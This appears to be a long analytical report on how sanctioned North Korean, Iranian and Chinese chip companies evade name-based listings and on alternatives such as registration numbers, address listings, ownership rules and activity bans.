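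Nobody outside the Council can work out what share of recommendations the committees accepted. The North Korea panel put the listings it proposed in 2015 in a confidential annex. Some governments may have preferred this, because a company that sees its name in a published proposal can move its money before a freeze.

#### From New York to the company's bank

After the Security Council lists an entity, governments still have to act on the listing. The UN Panel of Experts wrote that listed entities exploit "time lags" between the Council's decisions and their implementation. It said the delays may be due to lack of will, lack of technical capacity or gaps in national law, and advised governments to review their laws.

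In March 2013 the Council told states, in resolution 2094, to block financial services that could help North Korea's weapons programmes. Russia, for example, put this into effect by presidential decree in December, nine months later. In China, Green Pine's Beijing office kept its business licence until 11 December 2012, seven months after the company was listed. Hong Kong's company registry still showed Leader (Hong Kong) International as active two years after the Council listed it in January 2013 for arranging KOMID's shipments. The panel found no sign that Leader was doing any business by then, so this delay may have been harmless.

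A company can also say that it never heard of the listing. Mariner's Shipping, the Thai firm that employed OMM's representative in Bangkok, told the panel that nobody had informed it of the listing before the panel e-mailed it in August 2014. The panel accused the firm of hiding its relationship with the representative. The firm's excuse is convenient, but it could be true, because a small shipping agent may not subscribe to the UN's e-mails or be in regular contact with its country's finance ministry.

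Countries copy UN changes into their own lists at very different speeds. In November 2026 the United Kingdom copied a change to the North Korea list within days. Switzerland added a group of Iranian companies whose UN designations had been restored to its list on 12 December 2025, 75 days after snapback, according to SECO (2025). A company with business in several countries could have used such a gap to move money to the slowest country.

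### The end of both panels

The North Korea panel worked from 12 June 2009 to 30 April 2024 and published two reports a year, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025). In March 2024 Russia vetoed the resolution to renew the panel's mandate. The veto led to a General Assembly debate, according to Global Issues' *DPRK Korea* (2026), but the Assembly cannot overturn a veto.

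The list remains in force and the committee continues, but without the panel that searched company registers, compared signatures and brought it the results. Any government can still send information, though governments had seldom done so when the Council asked them about renamed ships.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments set up after the veto, does some of the panel's work. It can publish a new company name, which a careful bank can then add to its own screening. But the team is not a UN body, and it cannot amend the UN list or, as the committee's panel could, formally recommend an amendment. Three of its members, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, are permanent members of the Council and could propose the name, but Russia or China could then object. The panel included experts from both of those countries, so its findings were harder than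 the team's to dismiss as the work of North Korea's opponents.

Snapback revived the Iran panel's mandate, but Council members have to agree on the experts by consensus, and they appointed none in the following year, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. In April 2026 China and Russia rejected the candidates whom the UN Secretariat had proposed, and on 17 September they vetoed a renewal of the mandate. Eleven members voted for the renewal, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

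Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, then told the General Assembly that the panel would no longer operate but that the sanctions still bound every member state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States wants a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). If that body resembles the team for North Korea, it could find Iran's new front companies but could not add them to the list.

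### Committees without chairs

The dispute over Iran has also slowed the North Korea committee. Each year the Council's members allocate the chairs of all its committees as a single package, so a disagreement about one chair holds up the rest. They did not agree on the 2025 package until 29 May. For 2026, China and Russia refused any package that included the 1737 Committee, which they do not recognise, while the United States, Britain and France insisted on including it, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

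To get around this, Colombia proposed that the 1737 Committee meet and appoint its own chair, and that the Council then announce the other chairs without mentioning Iran. The three Western members were willing to accept the plan, but China and Russia were apparently uncomfortable with it because it required the 1737 Committee to meet.

There was still no agreement in mid-August, the longest delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). This meant that the North Korea committee had had a chair for only about seven of the previous nineteen and a half months. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the Iran committee still had neither a chair nor a panel in September.

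While the committees have no chairs, the country that holds the Council's presidency that month fills in. The presidents have generally processed requests for new listings and exemptions, so the committees can still act. But they do only the urgent work and are less likely than a chair to follow up on unfinished matters. A missing alias is rarely treated as urgent, although it can cause a bank to miss a listed entity. Presidents can also decline a task for political reasons. In May 2026 China held the presidency and did not circulate the 1737 Committee's report, which had to wait for Colombia's presidency in June.

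### What the committees changed in 2025 and 2026

Two permanent members oppose any update to the Iran list, so it has probably not changed since its return. The North Korea list changed at least once, on 13 November 2026, when the committee amended the entry for Mansudae, the monument builder. The committee announced the amendment in UN press release SC/16512, which Mr. Sanctions reproduced. The entry's name, alias and address match those in a 2025 copy in the Latvian business database Lursoft.

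An earlier amendment, announced by the UN Security Council on 17 September 2024, updated the party and government posts of one North Korean official, Ri Pyong Chul. Both amendments came after the panel ended, and neither added a name that a bank could search for. Nine years after its listing, Mansudae's entry still has only one alias and does not mention its Namibian company.

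## Does a listing still hurt a company that can change its name?

A listing usually still hurts such a company, but often fails to stop its trade. A new name can get the company past routine checks, but its own middlemen know who their customer is and can charge for the risk. It is unclear how much this adds to the company's costs, because most of the evidence consists of investigators' judgements, interviews and a few cases.

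The argument that listing is useless has three premises: a new name costs next to nothing, the banned trade continues anyway, and the company learns of the listing in time to hide. If all three are true, a listing does no damage and may even help the company by revealing which of its names to stop using.

### What a new name costs

Renaming a ship takes little effort. Ocean Maritime Management (OMM) renamed 13 ships in about nine weeks. North Korea was renaming ships before the UN had a sanctions list, and the UN Panel of Experts cited two examples in 2011. India caught the *Kuwolsan* carrying missile parts for Libya in 1999, and the Spanish navy stopped the *So San* in 2002 with Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. Both ships later got new names.

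Losing its old name can do more harm to a company that sells machines, which needs customers to find it, than to one that buys valves for a missile factory, which needs little more than an address and money. Two years after Ryonha was listed, North Korean publications were still openly advertising its machine tools. KOMID, the arms dealer, needs a public name less because it sells to governments, which can find out privately who they are dealing with.

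A new name also does not get rid of old debts. The bank that demanded repayment from Irano Hind, the listed Iranian tanker company, already knew its borrower, so renaming would not have helped. (American and European sanctions on the parent company may have contributed to Irano Hind's troubles.)

A company with a valuable brand or public shareholders, such as a large AI developer, would lose far more by changing its name than a shell company would. Its customers look for it by name, and it would have to announce the new name to its investors, so a sanctions committee could read it too. But some businesses keep their customers after a name change. Iran's container line kept almost the same place in the world rankings when HDSL replaced IRISL, perhaps because companies shipping goods to Iran had few alternatives.

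### Trade at a higher price

Much of the banned trade has continued. Investigators found two pressure transmitters in the debris of a North Korean Unha-3 rocket. According to the UN Panel of Experts (2015), a North Korean company had bought them in 2006 and 2010 from Royal Team Corporation, which said it had been told they were for the oil industry. Between the two sales, a court in Taiwan indicted Royal Team for exporting strategic technology to North Korea. Chang (2025) cites a report that China was still taking part in the banned coal and iron ore trade in 2025. South Korea's president said in January 2026 that North Korea could make enough material for 10 to 20 nuclear weapons a year, according to *North Korean Sanctions are not leading to Denuclearization* (2026).

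The sanctions have not stopped North Korea's weapons programmes, but without them it might have built more weapons, or built them sooner. In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts judged that sanctions had made the nuclear programmes and arms trade "more difficult and expensive". It thought illicit deals were costing North Korea more and earning it less. North Korea had revealed a uranium enrichment programme in November 2010, but the panel thought the country might have acquired much of it before the sanctions began.

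That judgement covers all the sanctions together. Only eight entities were on the list at the time, so cargo inspections and bans on goods probably accounted for much of their effect. For example, North Korean ships caught with illegal cargo were rarely full. They generally took no ordinary freight on the way out, to avoid ports where inspectors might board, and earned money only on the way home. Renaming would not have prevented this loss, because inspectors can board a ship whatever its name.

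The number of foreign ships flying North Korea's flag fell from 309 in 2006 to 116 by the time of the panel's 2011 report. The panel attributed the drop to owners avoiding the extra scrutiny that the flag attracted after the first sanctions. Most of these ships belonged to Syria-based companies, and they were scrutinized because of their flag rather than any listing of their owners.

### Two companies after their listing

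China revoked the business licence of the Beijing office of Green Pine, an arms dealer, on 11 December 2012, seven months after the 1718 Committee listed the company. The office had been registered for almost ten years. The listing was probably the reason, although China had also revoked a licence of Heungjin, KOMID's trading company, years before Heungjin was listed.

The closure of Green Pine's Beijing office probably did limited damage. Green Pine lost the right to trade in the city under its best-known name, but at least one other office, under one of its aliases, kept its licence there. Choe Kwang Hyok, a former Green Pine representative, turned up at two other companies in Beijing. Green Pine also lost the planned Australian partner in its mining venture after the stock exchange took action.

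The listing of Leader (Hong Kong) International looks more like a success. The Council listed the company in January 2013 for helping to arrange KOMID's shipments, and two years later the UN Panel of Experts had found no evidence that it had been active since. The panel could have missed business Leader did under another name, but a company that mainly arranges shipments would struggle once carriers and banks refused to deal with it.

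KOMID probably found Leader easy to replace. Seven months after Leader's listing, KOMID's reported president signed missile contracts with a Sudanese buyer through another company. Winning International Consulting Group, one of the firms that had acted as Leader's company secretary, had also been secretary to companies that the panel investigated over luxury goods. Winning's director had given a false address to the Hong Kong registry. Customers can buy another shell company from a firm like this, so even a listing that puts a shell out of business may barely inconvenience the company behind it.

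### Access to banks

The panel found in 2015 that most of the North Korean transactions it had investigated were in US dollars and went through accounts at banks in the United States. Banks screen names, but North Korea got past their checks by having other companies start the payments. Some of these payments were made before the company concerned was listed, so they are weak evidence that listed companies kept their access to banks.

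North Korea also moved money as cash. In February 2014 a South-East Asian country arrested three North Koreans at an airport carrying $450,000 in undeclared cash. It later released them because it could not charge them under its own laws. They worked for a front company of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which was not yet on the UN list. Carrying cash is slow and risky, so its use suggests that at least some North Korean traders found banks hard to use. But the bureau's front needed cash couriers even though it was unlisted.

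North Korea asked for $679,000 still owed to it by people facing charges in Mongolia over an attempted sale of MiG-21 fighter jets. Mongolia blocked the transfer after the panel pointed out Mongolia's duties under resolution 2094. Those duties cover financial services that could help the weapons programmes, whether or not the recipient is on a list.

### Does listing warn the target?

Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work*, find that sanctions "bite" most when the target does not expect them. A target that expects them can build up stocks, look for other markets and rely less on foreign money. In a database of nearly 200 cases, about 40 per cent of the sanctions that changed a target's behaviour did so in the first year, while about 60 per cent of the failures had lasted more than three years. These figures overstate the advantage of the early years, because governments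 tend to lift sanctions that have worked, so those that remain are mostly failures.

OMM had plenty of warning, because Panama found the weapons on OMM's ship a year before the listing. But Green Pine and Namchongang learned much less from the listing, since they already had other offices and names before the first UN sanctions on North Korea.

The warning matters most for property that a company can move quickly, such as a bank balance. A factory cannot move, and a ship in a foreign port may need days to leave. Intelligence agencies can watch a company in secret, but a listing is hard to hide from its target because suppliers must know about it to act on it.

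### Better middlemen

A stronger objection is that sanctions made North Korea better at buying. Park (2014) complained in *The Key to the North Korean Targeted Sanctions Puzzle* that researchers had studied financial sanctions almost entirely from the side of the country imposing them. John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT therefore interviewed defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, whose job included evading sanctions. They presented their findings at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016).

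In the past, Walsh said, North Korean buyers might make day trips across the Chinese border, and old freighters delivered many of the goods. From 2009 the buyers moved to Chinese cities with their families and worked with professional local middlemen. Park argued that sanctions helped cause this change. As the risk rose, private Chinese companies asked for higher commissions rather than refusing North Korean business, and the higher commissions attracted more capable companies. These companies subcontracted the transport and paid for the goods themselves, and the North Koreans paid them only at the end, so investigators had no early payments to notice.

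Surprisingly, more risk can attract better companies. In an invented example, a small trader and a professional middleman can both obtain a machine, and each would lose $1 million if caught. Before the sanctions, neither had any chance of being caught.

| | Small trader | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Fee required before sanctions | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of being caught afterwards | 10% | 1% |
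| Expected loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Fee required after sanctions | $110,000 | $60,000 |

Before the sanctions, the buyer chooses the small trader. Afterwards the professional is cheaper than the trader, but charges six times what the trader used to. The sanctions have made the purchase more expensive and harder to detect, so Park's argument is compatible with the panel's judgement that costs had risen. Renaming the buyer might lower the chance of being caught, and therefore the fee, but the middleman would still want some payment for the risk.

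It is less certain that sanctions were the main cause. Park also described how Chinese premier Wen Jiabao's visit to Pyongyang in October 2009 opened the way for more trade, and how North Korea earned large sums in China from coal when prices were high. More money and trade would have attracted better middlemen even without sanctions. The interviews are good evidence of how the buyers worked, but it is hard to use them to separate these causes. Park's argument is also about sanctions in general, so it can't be used to work out how much listing any one company added to its fees.

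The 2014 blog post *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has* accepted that North Korea had become better at evasion, but argued that the US Treasury had beaten other skilled money launderers, including al-Qaeda, Iran and the Medellín cartel. Three chosen examples don't prove much, and the Treasury has powers that a UN committee lacks. But enforcement against the middlemen could change the result in the table. If the professional had a $20 million business to lose, the same 1 per cent risk would add $200,000 to the fee, and the buyer would go back to the small trader.

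That requires governments to find the middlemen. The research group C4ADS counted 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016, compared with 67,163 that exported to South Korea, according to Fortune's *North Korea’s Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017). C4ADS considered this few enough for targeted action to work. That is still about 70 times as many as the entities on the UN's North Korea list, though most of these companies were probably doing legal business.

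### What the research on targeted sanctions found

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, compared UN targeted sanctions across countries. Its data cover all 23 country regimes between 1991 and 2014, divided into 63 episodes, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute, which hosted the project. For each episode, the researchers assessed whether the sanctions coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained what it could do, or signalled that it had broken an international norm.

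Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions were effective at coercing in 10 per cent of cases, and at constraining and signalling in 27 per cent each. With 63 episodes, that is at most about six successes at coercion and 17 at each of the other aims. These numbers are small, and judging success involves a good deal of opinion.

The figure for constraint may also overstate how well the sanctions work. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, the consortium's preliminary report, defines constraining a target to include raising its costs and "forcing changes in strategy". A company that has to move its trade to a front has changed its strategy, so its evasion could count towards the sanctions being rated a success. The definition is reasonable if the aim is to make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but not if the aim is to end it.

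The results describe whole episodes, which can combine arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes, so they cannot isolate the effect of listing one company. The consortium completed its statistical database in 2013, with an update planned for 2025–26, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. The 2013 database predates the OMM listing and the much broader North Korea sanctions of 2016 and 2017.

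### Stopping, raising costs and exposing

Renaming most undermines a listing when the aim is to stop a trade. If a bank or supplier checks only names, a single unlisted name is enough for the next order to go through. A listing can still stop a particular company, as it may have stopped Leader, while the trade moves to another company.

The **added cost** of a listing is harder to escape by changing names. The company still has to pay middlemen, keep spare companies ready and sometimes carry cash. These costs would matter much more to a business with thin profits than to a government that badly wants a missile part. Glocom's radios sold for hundreds of times the value of the electronic cards inside, so the company could probably have afforded very expensive middlemen.

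Exposing a company works until it adopts a name that nobody has connected to it. How much exposure hurts also depends on whose opinion matters to the target. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write that some people listed for financing terrorism felt no shame, because they believed in their cause, but their neighbours shunned them. A shell company has no neighbours to shun it, but its directors and suppliers do. Exposure can also work without a listing. Glocom's website went offline soon after the panel's enquiries, although neither Glocom nor its North Korean parent was on the UN list.

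## What can a list identify besides a name?

A sanctions list can identify a company by its people, registration number, address or owners. The Security Council can also ban an activity, such as exporting North Korean coal, without naming anybody. All of these still work after a company changes its name, but most of them fail once the business moves to a different company with different people. Broader rules are harder to get around, but they make banks and exporters stop and check many more innocent customers.

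### People

North Korea can replace a shell company quickly, but it trusts few people to run one. In 2018 the UN Panel of Experts reported that North Korean banks, including listed ones, had more than 30 representatives abroad. They lived in Asia and the Middle East, controlled bank accounts and dealt in bulk cash. A committee could list so few people individually. The Council had already listed some of them, including Tanchon's two representatives in Vietnam in March 2016. In December 2017 it listed 16 more people, most of them bank representatives.

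Listing a person freezes that person's property, including any company they own or control, but not a company that merely employs them. A bank that finds a listed person among a new customer's directors has a strong reason to investigate, but it still has to find out whether that person controls the company or the company acts for them.

The simplest way around a list of people is to put somebody else's name on the papers. *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes a French case. Two French companies bought American electronic components with both civilian and military uses, which then passed through several firms to a Russian company under US sanctions. One of the French companies appointed its owner's wife as manager less than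 a month before the United States listed her husband. The timing looks deliberate, though it may be a coincidence. France's financial intelligence unit named both husband and wife in a warning to banks, and the banks' reports helped to uncover the trade.

North Korea has similarly used foreigners to help set up front companies and open accounts for those companies, according to the UN Panel of Experts. A bank that looks only for North Korean directors will miss these companies.

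Checking people also produces mistakes. Many people share a name, and some UN entries give no date of birth or passport number to tell them apart. Some people have innocent links to a suspect company. Pak Won Il, the former Green Pine representative who later appeared at another North Korean firm, may simply have changed jobs. A professional director or company secretary can serve hundreds of companies, so a bank that treated everyone connected to a front's secretary as suspect would block many unrelated businesses.

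### Registration numbers

Most company registries give each company a number that it keeps when it changes its name. China's is the 18-character unified social credit code, which was introduced in October 2015 and replaced separate numbers for business registration, tax and other records. The last character is calculated from the others, so a computer can detect most typing errors.

| Number | After a change of name | After the business moves to another company |
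|---|---|---|
| Chinese unified social credit code | Same | Different |
| IMO company number, for shipping firms | Same | Different |
| Legal entity identifier, a code used in financial markets | Same | Different |
| IMO ship number | Same | Same, because it belongs to the ship |

A number also avoids the problem of spelling. The UN list didn't give the name of Green Pine's "Natural Resources" office in Chinese characters, so a bank in Beijing could have missed it. A matching number would have identified the office however its name was written.

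Yet registration numbers seem to be rare on the UN's lists. The standard entry has no field for one, so a committee has to put it under "other information". Mansudae's entry has none. But Ocean Maritime Management's entry includes an IMO company number, and in resolution 1929 the Council gave the Belgian VAT number of IRISL Benelux. For companies based in North Korea, a number might not help much, because foreign banks cannot search a North Korean company register. A number would be more useful for their offices and front companies in places such as China and Hong Kong, which have searchable registers.

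The people behind a company can escape a listed number simply by registering another company, as North Korea did for Ocean Maritime Management's ships. A number therefore detects renaming well but is almost useless against fronts and successors. It causes very few false alarms. Someone who unknowingly buys a listed company will find its assets frozen, but the freeze is supposed to apply until the committee removes the entry.

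The bank also needs the company's registration number. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, says in its guidance that effective screening depends on complete and accurate customer and payment data. A bank normally has its own customer's registration number, but may know little more than the name and account number of the company at the other end of a transfer.

### Addresses

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began listing addresses, adding eight in Hong Kong to its Entity List. The list covers foreign parties to whom exports of American goods and technology need a licence. It is not a UN list and does not freeze assets. The restrictions apply to any buyer, recipient or final user of such goods that uses one of the eight addresses, whatever its name.

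A list can identify an address as well as a name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024) explains that the bureau listed addresses because shell companies "can easily change their names or use multiple corporate identities". According to *OverRuled*, a guide to trade controls with China by the law firm Akin Gump, the bureau had verified that many companies whose activities risked breaking export rules were connected to these addresses. Large quantities of goods sent there had gone on to Russia.

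A shell company usually gets its address from a firm that provides addresses and secretarial services to many clients. The bureau wanted to make these firms more careful about whom they accept. A provider whose address goes on the list becomes much less useful to every client who buys American goods, including the honest ones. The UN Panel of Experts called this industry a "key vulnerability" in the financial sanctions on North Korea because it made front companies easy to create.

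A company can get around an address listing by moving. The Hong Kong entries are for single offices rather than whole buildings. Two are on different floors of the Ho King Commercial Centre, and two more, rooms 1318-19 and 1318-20 in Hollywood Plaza, seem to overlap. Listing single offices leaves most neighbouring tenants unrestricted, but a shell company might only have to move down the corridor to avoid the listing. Listing the whole building would prevent that, but it would also restrict every other tenant.

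The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, published in November 2024, added four more addresses along with 40 companies and other parties. It is hard to know how well listing addresses works, since a shell company that finds a less careful provider may not be noticed again.

The UN could not easily copy the method of listing addresses, because many of its entries have no useful address. Listing addresses could have helped identify the Beijing and Dandong offices that Ryonha opened under the alias Millim, since they shared addresses with other North Korean firms. But it would also have affected those firms, and sharing an address is not evidence that they had done anything for Ryonha.

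### Owners

The UN asset freeze extends to companies that a listed party owns or controls, but the resolutions set no percentage for ownership. The US Treasury's **50 percent rule**, set out in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), freezes any company in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule applies whether or not the company itself is on the Treasury's list, so a subsidiary cannot escape the freeze by changing its name.

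The rule applies to one level of ownership at a time. Suppose the United States has listed Orrin Valve, the invented valve maker. Orrin owns part of Tarn Holdings, which owns part of Brisk Pumps. No other listed party owns shares in Tarn or Brisk.

| Orrin's share of Tarn | Tarn's share of Brisk | Tarn frozen? | Brisk frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 49% | Yes | No |
| 49% | 50% | No | No |
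| 49% | 100% | No | No |

In the first row, Orrin owns half of Tarn, so Tarn counts as a blocked party too. Tarn owns half of Brisk, so Brisk is also frozen, although Orrin's share of Brisk is only 25 per cent (half of a half). In the last row, Orrin's share of Brisk is 49 per cent, but Brisk is not frozen. The result depends on whether each link in the chain reaches 50 per cent. If Orrin sells one percentage point of Tarn in the first row, both companies can fall outside the rule.

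Several listed owners could also once avoid a freeze on their company by splitting the shares among themselves, because the Treasury's 2008 guidance applied only when one blocked person owned at least half of a company. Since August 2014 the Treasury has added the stakes together. If Orrin owns 30 per cent of a company and another listed party owns 20 per cent, the company is now frozen, but it would not be if the second stake were 19 per cent.

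Iran's national shipping line, IRISL, held 51 per cent of the tanker company Irano Hind, just above the ownership threshold in the Treasury's rule. India's state shipping company held the other 49 per cent. Under that rule, listing IRISL would have been enough to freeze Irano Hind without a separate entry. The freeze would also have affected the Indian partner, which owned nearly half the company.

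Owners sometimes reduce their stakes to below the ownership threshold. In January 2019 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal and its parent company, En+, after the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 per cent to under 45. Deripaska stayed on the list. The Treasury had also required changes to the En+ board, so it evidently did not think a smaller shareholding alone would end his control.

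The Treasury's 50 percent rule misses companies that are controlled by means other than majority ownership. If Orrin owns 49 per cent of Tarn and the other shares belong to its manager's cousin, Orrin may well give all the orders. The UN's wording would then cover Tarn even though the Treasury's rule would not. OFAC advises caution with such companies and warns that it may list them later. But the 50 percent rule is much easier to apply, because a bank can work out shares from company records. Control depends on who gives instructions to whom, and that test had already left governments unsure in the Iran sanctions. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Treasury's approach to export licences with its Affiliates Rule.

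Both tests require knowing who the real owners are. Many countries told FATF they were concerned that governments are inconsistent in collecting this information or making it available. A company can evade the 50 percent rule by registering a false shareholder as easily as it can evade a check on people by registering a false director.

### Bans on an activity

With North Korea, the Council increasingly banned whole trades. It banned coal exports in stages. Resolution 2270, of March 2016, banned them except for sales that served people's livelihoods and did not raise money for the weapons programmes. This exemption was nearly impossible to police, because a customs officer cannot tell from a load of coal how the payment will be spent. China's coal imports from North Korea rose that year, to about 22 million tonnes. The Council set an annual limit in November 2016, in resolution 2321, and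 banned the exports completely in August 2017, in resolution 2371.

The following month, resolution 2375 banned joint ventures with North Korean partners and gave most existing ones 120 days to close. In December, resolution 2397 ordered countries to send North Korean workers home. None of these measures depends on a company's name, so port officials who find North Korean coal on a ship have to stop the shipment, whoever the seller is.

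Cambodia seized two ships carrying North Korean coal in 2024, according to FATF. The *HJL*, seized in February with 12,000 tons, had turned off its identification signal after approaching North Korean waters, and later sailed under a false name while broadcasting that it was at anchor. The *CNI*, seized in May with 4,800 tons, had taken on the coal from a North Korean vessel at sea. A logistics company in a third country had arranged that shipment and used false documents to conceal the coal's origin. Courts convicted people in both cases of entering Cambodia illegally and trying to smuggle goods. Neither charge required linking the coal to a listed company.

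Traders can get around such a ban by lying about the goods. The UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea was still exporting almost everything the Council had banned, and earned nearly $200 million from these exports between January and September 2017. Its coal shippers hid the coal's origin with false papers, misleading routes and transfers in other ports. North Korea also earned income from joint ventures abroad that had no open links to it or to any listed company. Inspectors enforcing an activity ban must therefore still identify the country, even though they no longer need to identify the seller.

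The Council's exceptions also create more work for inspectors. Foreign coal may pass through the North Korean port of Rajin, which Russia uses, so an inspector cannot assume that all coal from there is illegal. A complete ban also harms people who have nothing to do with missiles, such as miners and foreign investors in ordinary businesses. The Council knowingly accepted this harm in 2017, after North Korea had tested intercontinental missiles and its largest nuclear bomb.

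Banning a type of goods would have worked less well against Iran's missile makers, whose buyers ordered ordinary items such as valves. A ban on valve exports to Iran would have stopped those orders, but also thousands of legitimate ones for refineries and water works. North Korean coal was much simpler for the Council to ban because every shipment earned money for the same government.

### Matching more loosely

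Banks can combine several of these details and look for partial matches. This finds more disguised companies but also produces more false alarms, and their number can grow quickly.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month and takes ten minutes to check each alert. Of those payments, 100 involve a listed company. In 40 of them the company uses its listed name, and in 25 it uses a variant spelling. Another 20 are under an unlisted name but share an address or a director with a list entry. The last 15 match nothing on the list.

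| What the bank matches | Real cases found | Missed | False alarms | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact names | 40 | 60 | 200 | 40 hours |
| Exact and similar names | 65 | 35 | 5,000 | 844 hours |
| Similar names, addresses and directors | 85 | 15 | 30,000 | 5,014 hours |

Adding similar names takes about 32 hours of work for each extra case found, and adding addresses and directors takes about 209. At the loosest setting, staff must review 354 alerts to find one real case, and people who do this all day will start to dismiss alerts too quickly. If they wrongly dismiss one real case in five, the bank stops 68 payments instead of 85. Careful staff checking names alone would have stopped 65, with about a sixth of the work. Even the loosest setting misses the last 15 payments, because the companies behind them changed everything that the bank checks.

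More information about each customer can reduce false alarms. FATF recommends checking alerts against company registers, ownership records and other databases. This can work well for people, since a different date of birth usually proves that the bank has the wrong person. It is riskier for companies, because if an alert comes from a shared director and the bank closes it because the registration numbers differ, the bank will clear the kind of front company it was looking for.

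In FATF's public consultation, 67 per cent of private-sector respondents cited monitoring transactions for unusual patterns as a good way to detect evasion, while 50 per cent cited screening against lists. Monitoring can find a company that shares no details with a list entry, such as a dealer in nuts that suddenly sells electrical inverters. Authorities in the United Arab Emirates came across a supposed seller of this kind while investigating forged shipping papers. But monitoring also stops many ordinary companies that are trying something new.

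### Who pays for the checking

Broad rules leave businesses to do research that officials have usually done when a government lists a company by name. If the government instead bans dealings with every company that a listed party owns or controls, each bank and exporter has to investigate its own customers. The law firm Akin Gump titled its alert from the week the Treasury revised its rule *New Sanctions Guidance Increases Due Diligence Burden on Companies* (2014). Hundreds of banks may investigate the same shareholder, and a small exporter may not be able to investigate anyone. Some businesses will avoid the expense by refusing all customers from a country or trade that looks risky, which harms honest companies there.

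Supporters of broad rules can reply that banks and service providers already have much of the information. Anti-money-laundering laws in most countries require a bank to find out who owns its customers. A firm that rents out an address knows who its clients are or could easily ask, while a sanctions committee in New York would need months to learn the same thing. It takes less work for the provider to check a client once than for every government and supplier to look for that client later under a series of names.

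This is a good reply where reliable records exist and the rule is clear. It is much weaker where the owner is hidden behind a relative or the rule depends on control. FATF warns that businesses may struggle to detect complex schemes through their normal checks unless governments share information with them. It also rated only 16 per cent of the countries it assessed as substantially or highly effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions on weapons proliferation.

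The UN's present rules arguably give businesses a broad duty to investigate but list entries that do little to help them. The committees could reduce this burden without broadening the sanctions. For example, the North Korea panel looked up the Chinese registrations of Millim's and Green Pine's offices, and the committee could have added the registration numbers to the two companies' entries.

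## What has happened when AI and chip companies were listed by name?

Since 2019 the United States has put several Chinese AI and chip companies on its Entity List, and some of their business continued through companies that were not on it. Much of that trade was legal. The Entity List has nearly always covered only the companies it names, while a UN asset freeze also covers whatever a listed company owns or controls. For the most advanced AI chips, the United States now relies more on where a buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered than on names. On 19 November 2026 it extended this test to companies that rent large amounts of computing power in other countries.

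### A licence requirement instead of a freeze

The US Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to flag parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. It later extended the list to cover other activities it considered contrary to American security or foreign policy, as Liang (2026) explains in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to anyone on the list, and Commerce usually refuses.

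| | UN designation | US Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Security Council, or a committee of its 15 members by consensus | A committee of US government departments, by majority |
| Main effect | Freezes assets and bans providing new funds or resources | Requires a licence for goods, software and technology under US export law |
| Who must obey | Every member state, through its own laws | Anyone who handles such goods, in any country |
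| Money and property | Frozen | Unaffected |
| Companies the listed party owns | Covered | Not covered while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |

A company on the US Entity List keeps its money, factories and existing chips. It can still borrow from a bank in London and sell to customers in Brazil, and no other government has to enforce the listing. But the United States also claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, so a chip factory in Taiwan has to check the list too.

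Adding a name to this list takes much less agreement than in the Security Council. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decide, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. A majority of them can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is a risk, but they don't have to prove that it broke the law. Commerce can then publish the addition without advance notice or public comment. In principle, this should make the list far easier to keep up to date than the UN's.

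### Sugon, Inspur and Sophgo

Commerce listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers and servers, in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded another server maker, Nettrix, about six months after the listing. Nettrix became a partner of Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. Commerce listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after its founding.

Nettrix looks like a successor to Sugon in the way that Green Pine succeeded the North Korean arms dealer KOMID, by taking over much of its trade. But American companies could legally sell Nettrix ordinary processors until 2025, as long as the goods did not go on to Sugon. Whether Sugon controlled Nettrix would have mattered under a UN freeze, but it did not matter under the Entity List because Nettrix was a separate company either way. Engineers may also decide on their own to leave an employer that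 can no longer buy processors and start a firm that can.

Inspur did not need to set up a new company, because Commerce listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but not its affiliate Inspur Electronic Information, one of the world's largest server makers. The affiliate shared the Inspur name, had the same main shareholder and was publicly traded, so the connection was not hidden. Commerce added it and five other Inspur companies to the list in March 2025. Sales to the affiliate in the two years between resulted from how the United States had written the rule, and they were not evasion unless the goods went to the parent.

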